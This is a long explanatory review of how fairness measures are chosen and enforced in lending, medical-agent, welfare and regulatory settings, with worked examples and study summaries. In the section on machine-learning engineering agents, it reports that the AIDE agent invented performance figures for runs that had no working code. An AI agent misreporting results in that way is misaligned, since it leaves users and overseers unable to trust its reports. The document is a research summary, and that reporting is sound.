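|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which they can't be. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended the milder alternative, but Upstart had since updated its model, so the law firm recommended its method for future updates instead.

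Upstart rejected the 10-point rule because its own method tests both models on the same subsets and examines the difference on each one. Suppose the existing model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five subsets, and an alternative is about 5 points worse on every one. The standard error of the existing model's average is about 7 points, so the alternative is comparable by Relman Colfax's reasoning, but it is clearly worse by Upstart's because its error is higher on every subset.

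Upstart's method is better for finding out whether an alternative is less accurate, because it removes the variation that affects both models equally. But it can also detect differences too small to matter. Relman Colfax wanted its interval to allow for such differences, but the interval's width depends on how much testing Upstart does. With 15 results instead of five, it would shrink to about 5 points, and the milder alternative would only just fall within it. The firm considered 5 points too narrow because the extra results aren't independent. Neither method is based on how much money the banks and investors could reasonably be expected to give up.

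Relman Colfax also checked whether small differences in error carried over to later loans. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the firm's argument that small differences found during development may not last. However, the later loans weren't a fully independent test, because the firm had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove.

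The monitorship ended without agreement on the tolerance, although Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a company that insists an alternative model perform as well as the existing one will rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have already optimised the existing model for the metric used in the comparison. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

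Upstart also developed a new search method that it considered more effective, but because of the cost of running it, the company planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally use an older method. So Upstart and its monitor agreed on the measure and the trigger, but could still have deployed different models.

### Agents told to be fair

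Machine-learning engineering agents are programs that use a language model to write, run and improve code for training other models. The user provides data and describes the task in plain language. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested whether two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, would build a fair classifier for melanoma, a type of skin cancer.

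The training data were about 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. The researchers wrote four instructions, each adding detail to the one before:

1. A dermatologist needs a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign.
2. "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. The difference in AUC between light and dark skin should be minimal, without compromising overall performance.
4. The agent may use methods such as resampling the images or giving some groups more weight in training.

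Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, for 56 runs in total. Richter and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured overall AUC and the AUC gap, the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin-tone groups. They also read the code to see what the agents had done about fairness.

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
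|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | No fairness measure; never read the skin-tone data | About half the runs used skin tone as an input; no fairness methods |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | No fairness measure; never read the skin-tone data | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted by diagnosis |
| Named measure | 3 of 7 runs measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Much the same as with the hint, but 2 runs reported AUC by group |
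| Named methods | All 7 runs measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 runs reweighted by skin tone |

The vague hint made no visible difference to AIDE's approach to fairness. MLZero responded to it by giving more weight to some diagnoses, which has no direct connection with skin tone. AIDE measured the gap in three of seven runs when the instruction named the measure, up from none of seven, but with so few runs the increase could be luck. If three of these 14 runs were going to measure the gap whatever the instruction, all three would be among the seven with the named measure about one time in ten. An increase from none to seven is much too large to explain that way.

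More checking didn't produce fairer classifiers. Even with named methods, the agents' pipelines did worse on both AUC and the AUC gap than the best human-expert pipeline, and their results varied a lot between runs. All of them scored at least 10 points lower on AUC than a panel of dermatologists. For the darkest skin tones, the classifiers' AUC was often close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Reweighting didn't fix this, and requiring equalised odds would only have made the classifier worse for everyone else.

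AIDE's reports were also unreliable at first, because a bug let some runs finish without working code and the agent then invented performance figures for them. Richter and colleagues had to fix the software before they could run the experiment.

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and AIDE also used o4-mini. These models date from 2025. Newer agents write much better code, so they would probably avoid the bugs and might train a more accurate classifier. They might also check for a skin-tone gap unprompted. But "be fair towards skin tone" would be just as ambiguous for them, since it could mean equal selection rates, equal TPRs, equal AUCs or not using skin tone as an input.

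*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of language models, used the last of these meanings. It had ten models write code for tasks such as predicting creditworthiness and choose the inputs themselves. The models used protected and other sensitive attributes in about 88% of cases. They were able to leave inputs out. Llama 3.3, for instance, used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. A general instruction to avoid bias didn't help. An explicit ban on sensitive attributes, combined with an instruction to think step by step, helped most. The newest model tested was GPT-5 Mini, so these results are also somewhat dated.

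When AIDE had only the vague hint, it never read the skin-tone data. This is right by Bui and colleagues' standard but a failure by Richter and colleagues', because nobody can measure a gap between skin tones without knowing them. Lenders can satisfy both standards by separating model-building from testing, so that the builders work without group data and the testers use it. An agent could do the same by excluding the attribute from the inputs and using it only to evaluate the results, but "be fair" is not a clear instruction to do so.

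### What a named measure changes

Naming a measure or method changed what lenders and agents checked. Lenders converged on the CFPB's method of estimating race, Upstart began searching for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, and AIDE began measuring a gap it had previously ignored. But this didn't guarantee a better model. Upstart and its monitor still disagreed about what trade-off was acceptable, and the agents couldn't train a classifier that worked well on dark skin.

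Richter and colleagues' third instruction has the same weakness as the Upstart agreement. It tells the agent to minimise the AUC gap "without compromising overall model performance", which specifies a measure but no usable tolerance for lost performance. Read strictly, the instruction rules out any loss of AUC, however much the gap would shrink, the position Relman Colfax criticised.

Most lenders took some action even without a named measure, but AIDE took none. Lenders expected an examiner to ask for their results, and the agents had no such check. AIDE and MLZero choose between candidate pipelines by predictive performance, so a pipeline with a smaller skin-tone gap has no advantage in the search unless the score includes the fairness measure.

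### Tools that leave the measure to the user

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is an older approach in which software tries many models and settings and returns the one that does best on a metric the user supplies. Some versions can also optimise a fairness measure. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, conclude that AutoML can support work on fairness but can't replace it, partly because important decisions come before and after the model is trained. They think it can help people who don't know what they want, because it makes it easy to train models for several measures. Users can then compare the results and work out what fairness should mean in their case.

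*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to this process. It analyses a dataset, identifies likely protected attributes and suggests a fairness measure, which the user can accept or replace. It then tunes a model to meet the user's limit on the gap. In tests on predicting income and bar exam results, it met a limit of 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01, for both demographic parity and equalised odds. With one training method, the income models were about 84% accurate under demographic parity and 85% under equalised odds for all five language models tested.

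A user who accepts the suggestion may still not learn its trade-offs. Dai and colleagues report only the gap that each model targeted, so their results don't show how large the equalised odds gap was in the models tuned for demographic parity. A model that meets the limit may also not be useful. One bar exam model met the demographic parity limit with 72.5% accuracy, while the same method reached about 90% with other language models. The terminology could also confuse users. Dai and colleagues mention statistical parity as another measure that they could easily add, although it is another name for demographic parity.

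*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system in which one agent works out the fairness requirements for the user and adds them to the task description, another reviews the code against them, and a third repairs it. This could help a user who would never think to mention fairness. But the reviewing agent reads only the code, not test results. It could notice that a loan model uses race as an input, but it couldn't find a gap in TPR, which depends on the data as well as the code.

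## Arguments and procedures for choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the labels, the harm and what the decision-maker owes to the people affected, so the formulas alone can't tell a user whether to accept or replace a suggested measure. People who disagree about the measure usually disagree about one of these.

### The case for equalised odds

The argument for equalised odds has three premises: the true labels record what matters, the harm to prevent is a wrong decision (such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it), and mistakes should fall evenly. It follows that people with the same label should face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group.

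Medical diagnosis fits this argument. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, discusses a system that helps doctors diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. A missed case can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment. If heart failure is more common in one group than another, the system should not be made to diagnose it in equal shares of both.

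In many other uses, the claim about labels is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that past managers marked 100 capable members of group B as unqualified, so that B has 300 qualified applicants, not the recorded 200. If Model 1 treats those 100 like everyone else with the same label, it selects 20 of them. Its real TPR in group B is then 180 / 300 = 0.60, compared with 0.80 in group A. An audit that uses the managers' records still finds a TPR gap of zero.

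A label can also be accurate and still reflect discrimination. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment potential. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If employers discriminate against these groups, the groups' job prospects really are worse, and a model that predicted them perfectly would satisfy equalised odds. The better remedy here is a different label, such as how much each person would gain from the support.

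The claim that wrong decisions are the harm is also open to dispute. Someone whom a lender correctly refuses still goes without credit. The perfect predictor makes no mistakes, yet it selects half of group A and a fifth of group B. Equal error rates will do little to satisfy anyone who thinks the difference in base rates is itself the injustice.

Finally, whether mistakes fall evenly on two groups depends on whether they are counted as a share of qualified people or of all applicants. Model 1 wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified people in each group, so its mistakes are even by the first count. But it wrongly rejects 100 of the 1,000 applicants in A and only 40 of the 1,000 in B, so by the second count they fall more heavily on A, even though the model is unfair to B by demographic parity. Amsterdam's welfare officials had to choose between these two ways of counting.

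### The case for demographic parity

Supporters of demographic parity typically claim that differences in labels between groups come from injustice or bad measurement. They add that the decision distributes a benefit, and that the decision-maker shouldn't pass the injustice on. If all of that is true, each group should receive the benefit at the same rate.

The first claim is well supported in lending. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*, Green, a data scientist who used to work at the CFPB, traces group differences in income and wealth to causes such as redlining, employment discrimination and bias in criminal justice. Lower income and wealth make it harder to keep up with payments, and missed payments lower a person's credit score.

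But showing that some of the difference is unjust doesn't justify equal selection rates. If the managers' 100 errors were the only problem, correcting them would raise group B's base rate from 0.20 to 0.30 and leave A's at 0.50. Someone who wanted equal selection rates would still have to show that the remaining gap of 0.20 is also error, or argue that the decision-maker must ignore it because of its causes.

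The claim about benefits depends on what happens to the people selected. Lowering B's threshold until Model 1 selects 500 people from each group adds 180 people from B, of whom 160 are unqualified. If the decision is a loan and unqualified people can't repay it, most of the people the policy was meant to help would default and damage their credit records. Green replies that the debate is usually about people close to the lender's threshold, who are still unlikely to default. That is a fair answer when a lender moves a threshold slightly, but it doesn't apply to these 180 people, because only one in nine of them would repay.

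Critics also ask why the lender should be the one to correct the injustice. According to Green, they believe a credit model should reflect the world as it is and is fair if it treats Black and white applicants with similar credit scores alike. This is conditional demographic parity with the credit score as the permitted factor. Opponents answer that the score already reflects discrimination, so controlling for the score hides what the test was supposed to find. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that the traditional focus on approval rates and interest rates overlooks other disparities that matter for access to credit, including differences in how well a model predicts for each group.

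When the number of places is fixed, as in most hiring, anyone arguing for parity also has to justify the loss to people from the other group who are turned away as a result.

### The case for the RMS gap

The RMS gap suits a model with many classes. Its supporters argue that every class matters, that large gaps matter more than small ones, and that developers need one number to compare models. These claims are reasonable for a researcher testing training methods on 28 occupations.

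The difficulty with the RMS gap is that it doesn't describe any affected person's chances. A qualified surgeon's chance of being recognised is the TPR for surgeons of her sex, and the gap for surgeons is how much higher a man's chance is. Suppose a developer cuts the gap for nurses from 0.20 to 0.05 and lets the gap for surgeons grow from 0.10 to 0.16. The RMS gap over these two occupations falls from 0.158 to 0.119, so the developer reports progress, although female surgeons are now at a greater disadvantage relative to men.

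Squaring also builds in a moral judgement that few people would choose. One gap of 0.20 counts as much as four gaps of 0.10, however many people work in each occupation. The RMS gap is useful for shortlisting models, but whoever approves the final one should look at the gap in each class.

### Decision trees and official guidance

A decision tree turns these claims into questions, ordered so that an early answer rules out some of the measures. A simple one could run as follows:

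1. Do the labels record what matters, and equally well for each group? If not, look for a better label. If there is none, compare selection rates.
2. Will anyone learn the true labels of the people the model rejects? If not, the TPR and FPR are out of reach.
3. Does the decision give people a benefit or impose a burden? For a benefit, compare how often the model wrongly withholds it from people who qualify. For a burden, compare how often the model wrongly imposes it on people who don't deserve it.
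4. Do both kinds of mistake hurt the people concerned? If so, use equalised odds.
5. Are there more than two classes? If so, answer the questions for each class.

For pretrial detention, question 3 leads to the FPR, the rate that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used. The tree does not cover some other uses, and Green gives the example of software that estimates what a house is worth. An estimate that is too high can hurt the buyer and one that is too low can hurt the seller, so it makes most sense to compare the size of the errors between groups.

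The order of questions in a decision tree can determine which measure it leads to. A tree whose first question is whether a score must mean the same thing in every group would lead to equal precision, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. A decision tree is therefore most useful to a team that already agrees on what the harm is and wants to avoid choosing a formula carelessly.

Official guidance tends to describe a process for choosing a measure without recommending one. Leslie and colleagues define six measures, four for groups and two for individuals, and tell project teams to consider the practical consequences of each in the setting where they will use it. Teams also have to check that their choice is lawful and consult people from several disciplines. They then publish a Fairness Position Statement for everyone affected, naming the measure and explaining in plain language why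 they chose it.

A published statement gives critics something definite to dispute, which is better than an unexplained "fair". It would be more useful if the team had to publish it before testing the model, so that the results couldn't influence the choice of measure.

### Deriving the measure from a welfare function

Another approach derives the measure from the value of the decisions. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* assigns a value to each of the four outcomes (selecting or rejecting a qualified or an unqualified person). If selecting a qualified person gains g compared with rejecting them, and selecting an unqualified person loses l, the best rule without a fairness constraint is to select anyone whose probability of being qualified is above l / (g + l). For example, a lender that earns $100 on a good loan and loses $400 on a bad one should lend to anyone whose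 probability of repaying is above 0.8.

The paper then adds a fairness constraint and finds the most valuable rule that satisfies it. This can expose a bad constraint. Under equal precision, for example, the best rule for the decision-maker sometimes selects the least promising members of one group and rejects its most promising.

Those values belong to the decision-maker. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, count the welfare of the applicants instead. Each person has a starting level of welfare, and selection adds a benefit, which can be negative. If u is a person's resulting welfare, the decision-maker maximises the sum over everyone of:

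u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log u when α = 1

The number α sets how much priority the worse-off get. With α = 0, only total welfare counts. As α grows, the worst-off person counts for more, and in the limit only that person counts. Economists and engineers most often defend and use α = 1, called proportional fairness.

Suppose one loan is left. It would raise the welfare of an applicant from group A from 10 to 15, or that of an applicant from group B from 5 to 8. With α = 0, the loan goes to A because a gain of 5 is more than a gain of 3. With α = 1, the gain is log(15 / 10) = 0.41 for A and log(8 / 5) = 0.47 for B, so the loan goes to B.

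Chen, Hooker and Leben apply this rule to two groups, one of which starts out worse off, and ask which values of α produce equal selection rates. In one of their three scenarios, members of the disadvantaged group gain somewhat less from selection, and selection rates are equal at α = 0.833 if 60% of all applicants are selected. Parity usually needs an α below 1, so proportional fairness (α = 1) usually requires a higher selection rate for the disadvantaged group. Concern for the worse-off may therefore justify selecting more of the disadvantaged group than demographic parity would.

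The conclusion reverses when selection can do harm. In the mortgage scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be harmed by getting a loan, because they would fail to repay it and face eviction. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, no value of α produces equal selection rates, because equal rates would require harmful loans. The objection about unaffordable loans therefore applies when parity requires the lender to lend to people who would not benefit.

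Equal TPRs, which Chen, Hooker and Leben call equalised odds, also follow in some cases. If the number of places equals the number of qualified people, equal TPRs arise only when the decision-maker selects exactly the qualified people. If there are fewer places, equal TPRs generally need a smaller α than equal selection rates do, so demographic parity reflects more concern for the worse-off. Chen, Hooker and Leben find predictive parity of little use, because it is informative only when the decision-maker selects more people than are qualified.

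These results about TPRs and precision assume that qualified people always come before unqualified people within each group. Model 1 doesn't meet this assumption. It selects 820 people when only 700 are qualified, and still misses 140 of the 700, so a developer can't get the right measure for Model 1 directly from the theorem. Someone also has to choose α and estimate how much each group gains from selection. Both tasks are hard, but people can discuss them sensibly without knowing anything about TPRs.

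### Asking the people affected

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step procedure for asking people directly: explain the measures, ask each person for their preferences, review the measures as a group and negotiate a shared choice. The researchers tried it with 18 people who had no background in AI. Each spent an hour with software that illustrated eight measures on a credit-rating model, ranked their top three and set the largest gap they would accept. The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, though one person missed the team session.

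Seven participants ranked conditional demographic parity first, with employment and savings among the permitted factors. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get the same result. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Equal opportunity and equalised odds got one first choice each, and demographic parity got none. The average gap between groups that participants considered acceptable was about 9 percentage points.

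All three teams agreed to combine conditional demographic parity with counterfactual fairness. Two decided to check conditional demographic parity first, across combinations of attributes such as age and sex, and keep counterfactual fairness in reserve for individuals. One participant suggested using counterfactual fairness when somebody complained. The third team chose the opposite order. To reach agreement, one team mostly voted, one sought unanimity and got stuck until somebody proposed a compromise, and one held a debate that a few members dominated.

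In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) let 30 people choose which characteristics to protect, match a measure to each one and invent their own measures. Four thought that only the ability to repay should matter, so the analysis covers the other 26. Of their 128 choices of measure, 31 were counterfactual fairness, 28 were custom measures, 20 were equal opportunity and at most three were demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different characteristics, and 15 wanted to protect people from being judged on whether they had registered a telephone. Ten had changed their priorities by the end of the session.

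Both studies are small and use one credit dataset and mostly young participants. Counterfactual fairness was popular, but the software tested it by changing a person's sex or age, leaving everything else the same and checking whether the decision changed. A model that ignores the attribute passes this test, even if other inputs stand in for it. The test is much weaker than Kusner and colleagues' causal definition, in which changing someone's sex would also change whatever depends on it. Participants who chose this measure to remove the influence of sex may not have known how little it guaranteed.

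Their limits would also be hard to enforce. In the second study, participants who chose equalised odds for foreign workers accepted an average gap of 3.2 points. The test data covered 200 applicants, and with 100 in each group and selection rates around 70%, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 6 points. The answers are good evidence that people want strict standards and aren't thinking of demographic parity, the easiest measure to calculate, when they think about credit, but they are weak evidence for any particular formula or number.

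Who answers also matters, because a panel drawn from the general public could misjudge what claimants want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on AI in welfare decisions, reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when they are paid to judge it accurately.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam followed most of this advice. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and the city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that uncovered real problems. It disclosed the model and its test results to journalists, and most of what follows comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years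 trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The labels were a problem. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. The city admitted that labelling cases "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and age.

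Here a positive decision means being flagged for investigation, which is a burden. The city compared several measures and got conflicting results. The table shows the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
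| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did nothing wrong (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the false positive share (second row). It reasoned that the harm comes from needless investigations, so each group should carry the same burden of them. It rejected the measure in the last row because that measure concerns how efficient the flags are and leaves out the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

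The false positive share is easier to calculate than the FPR because the city only has to investigate the people it flagged. To calculate the FPR, it would also need to know whether everyone else had done anything wrong.

But the measure doesn't protect innocent people equally. A group's false positive share is (1 − base rate) × FPR, and the figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the FPR would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have been about 30% more likely to be investigated than an innocent Dutch one.

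To close the gap, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more to those whose cases hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On past applications, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap in the last row of the table grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, since several gaps can often shrink together. A trade-off was likely here because the gaps started out in opposite directions. Flagging fewer doubtful non-Dutch cases and more doubtful Dutch ones evens out the wrongful investigations but makes flags on Dutch applicants even less reliable by comparison.

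The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city hadn't examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that fixing one group's gap could leave combined groups such as migrant women worse off. Even so, the city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

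The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was hardly any better at finding cases that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain. The developers had tuned their correction to earlier applications, and it may not have suited the new ones. Some of the gap may also have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 22% of 800 women and 18% of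 800 men, the difference would be only about two standard errors.

In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, a standard that no test could have met. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

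Stopping the pilot didn't remove the bias, because the city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that returning to the old process was itself a decision, according to the Pulitzer Center. The sensible test was whether the model was less biased than the caseworkers, and by how much, and the city had the caseworker data to set that test in advance.

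Choosing a different fairness measure would not have answered every objection. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to remove variables such as age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

### What a regulator could fix in advance

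Amsterdam had reasons for its choice of measure but still had trouble interpreting the results. A regulator that wants comparable and enforceable results has to specify more than the formula. The table lists five choices, with an example of each for a lender.

| Choice | Example of a rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Impact ratio for approvals, plus the share of good borrowers refused | Each firm reports the measure on which it does best |
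| Groups | Sex, race and their combinations, with a minimum number of people in each | A gap for parents or migrant women goes unnoticed |
| Tolerance | A ratio of at least 0.90, with a stated allowance for chance | Firms dispute whether a small gap counts |
| Data | All of last year's applications, with an agreed way of estimating outcomes for refused applicants | A model passes on old data and fails on live cases |
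| Tie-breaking rule | Approval gaps come first if they are large | One measure favours a change and another opposes it |

Regulators have said the least about tie-breaking. Green proposes a rule with three tiers. If the impact ratio is below 0.80 for any group, the lender looks for an alternative model that raises it, and only monitors the error rates. If the lowest ratio is between 0.80 and 0.90, the lender still looks for an alternative, but accepts one only if the ratio improves enough to justify any increase in wrongful refusals for another group. If every ratio is above 0.90, the lender can stop or work on the error rates, as long as the ratios stay above 0.90.

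Model 1, with a ratio of 0.64, falls in the bottom tier. The lender could therefore move to Model 2, although this raises the share of qualified group A applicants it refuses from 20% to 28%. In the middle tier, the lender needs an exchange rate between the ratio and wrongful refusals. If it requires a two-point gain in the ratio for each extra point of wrongful refusals, an alternative that raises the ratio from 0.84 to 0.92 would be acceptable if wrongful refusals rose by three points, but not if they rose by five. Green adapts this idea from work by Caro and colleagues. Its main merit is that the firm and the regulator have to state the rate before they know which model it will favour.

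Any fixed threshold can be gamed. A firm can reach a ratio of 0.80 by selecting fewer people from the better-off group or by choosing carelessly from the other. It can also test several samples and report the best. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, a ratio of 0.76. In a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the measured ratio will reach 0.80 about one time in six. If the firm tests five separate samples, the chance that at least one reaches 0.80 is better than even.

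A regulator can make this harder by choosing the sample itself and requiring the full table of counts for each group, from which anyone can calculate the other measures. Careless hiring from one group would then show up as a low TPR or low precision for that group, at least where outcomes are known. Firms could also prepare for a rule change by training models that leave the choice of measure open. But leaving these choices to firms has drawbacks too. Black and colleagues found that US lenders subject to fair lending law have a baseline of anti-discrimination practices that other industries largely lack, but that their testing methods vary widely.

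## Training a model so that the measure can be chosen later

Developers often have to train a model before anyone has decided which fairness gap to close. They can train an accurate score and set the thresholds later, train a score that stays accurate within many groups, or accept decisions that do tolerably well on several measures at once.

### One score, many thresholds

Models 1 and 2 use the same score, so an operator can switch between them without retraining by moving two thresholds. The operator can also reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by lowering only group B's threshold.

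Penalising the selection gap during training makes it harder to change the fairness measure later. The penalty alters the score itself, often by weakening inputs that differ between the groups, and some of those inputs also help to tell qualified people from unqualified ones. If the target then became equalised odds, no choice of thresholds could restore the information the score had lost.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested claims like the usual argument for building fairness into training, that it sacrifices less accuracy. Their large-scale tests found no such advantage. Ferrara later wrote that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimise accuracy and fairness together.

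They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually made post-processing close the gap completely, while the competing methods left part of it open, which is easier. The competing methods also started from different underlying models, so a better result could come from a better underlying model.

Cruz and Hardt fix the first problem with software that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap, not only zero. They fix the second by "unprocessing" each fairness-trained model, which means dropping its constraint and setting each group's threshold wherever accuracy is highest. This shows how good the underlying score is. Of the thresholds described so far, the strict one, with a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.08, is the most accurate for Model 2. It selects 400 people from group A and 208 from B, and raises accuracy from 78% to 85%. Unprocessing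 Model 1 also gives 85%, because both models use the same score.

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five US census datasets, which have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows and cover outcomes such as income and employment. The models came from 20 methods with 50 random configurations each. Four methods were ordinary kinds of model, and the other 16 paired one with a fairness technique. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate regardless of fairness, and set thresholds for four racial groups at every permitted equalised odds gap, in steps of 0.01. On test data, this one model with its adjusted thresholds matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap, within the margin of error. Further tests, including one on medical survey data, brought the total to 11,000 models in 11 settings, with the same result.

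On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate score came from a model trained with a fairness technique. So the result supports choosing the most accurate score however the developer obtained it, and doesn't show that fairness techniques are useless. They can make training much slower, though, and one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

The study covers only equalised odds on tabular data, so it leaves open what happens with images or text. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is close to optimal if the score is close to the best possible estimate of each person's chances. Woodworth and colleagues later constructed cases in which a developer restricted to simple models does worse by post-processing than by training for fairness directly. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of this in their datasets, perhaps because modern methods already predict tabular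 outcomes about as well as the data allow. A lender that must use a short, simple scorecard has less reason to be confident in post-processing. Favier and Calders also favour post-processing on theoretical grounds. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, they recommend a well-calibrated score with group thresholds over a more complex model.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's off-the-shelf threshold tool to models for criminal justice, lending, health, education and other uses, with demographic parity as the target. Among 14 models with a selection gap above 0.2, the tool narrowed the gap in nine and widened it in five. Among four with a gap below 0.05, it widened the gap in three.

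Most of these failures arose because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that had trained the models, and one kind of model, the random forest, almost memorises its training records. In a task predicting students' results, the random forest's gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. When the thresholds were chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007. The other four failures came from tiny groups, such as a single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test set, and disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people.

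The failures among nearly fair models are harder to dismiss. For one model of agricultural loans, the gap grew from 0.009 to 0.031. But the tool had also changed the objective, and the predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A model that flags almost nobody has little room for a gap, so the new objective, rather than the fairness constraint, may explain some of the increase. Narla's results are consistent with those of Cruz and Hardt, who set thresholds on separate data and used only large groups. But they show that a developer who plans to set thresholds later needs to keep back some labelled data.

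Enforcing fairness partly in training and partly afterwards doesn't seem to help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined the two approaches for equalised odds on two tabular datasets, and the combination generally performed between the two used alone.

### Scores that stay accurate within many groups

Group thresholds can only be as good as the score, and a score can be right about a group on average but wrong about parts of it. Suppose 50 women and 50 men in group B score 0.7, and 70 of the 100 are qualified, so the score is calibrated for B. But if 25 of the women and 45 of the men are qualified, the score overrates the women and underrates the men.

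Multicalibration rules this out. It requires that, in each of a long list of groups, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The groups can overlap, so the list might include women, group B and women in group B. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and showed that developers can achieve it efficiently for any collection of sufficiently large groups.

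Their method starts with any score, looks for a group and a score value where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects those people's scores and repeats. In the example, it would change the women's score to 0.5 and the men's to 0.9. The average squared difference between score and outcome for these 100 people would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Every correction reduces this error, so multicalibration needn't reduce accuracy. It does make the model more complex, according to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023).

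Calibration within groups helps when the target is unknown because the developer can work out the selection rate, TPR and FPR for any threshold from the scores alone. Suppose the developer recalibrates Model 1's score separately for each group and rounds it to five values in group B. In each row, the last two columns show the rates if the model selects everyone in that row and the rows above it.

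| Score in group B | People | Expected number qualified | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 208 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.14 | 112 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 80 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
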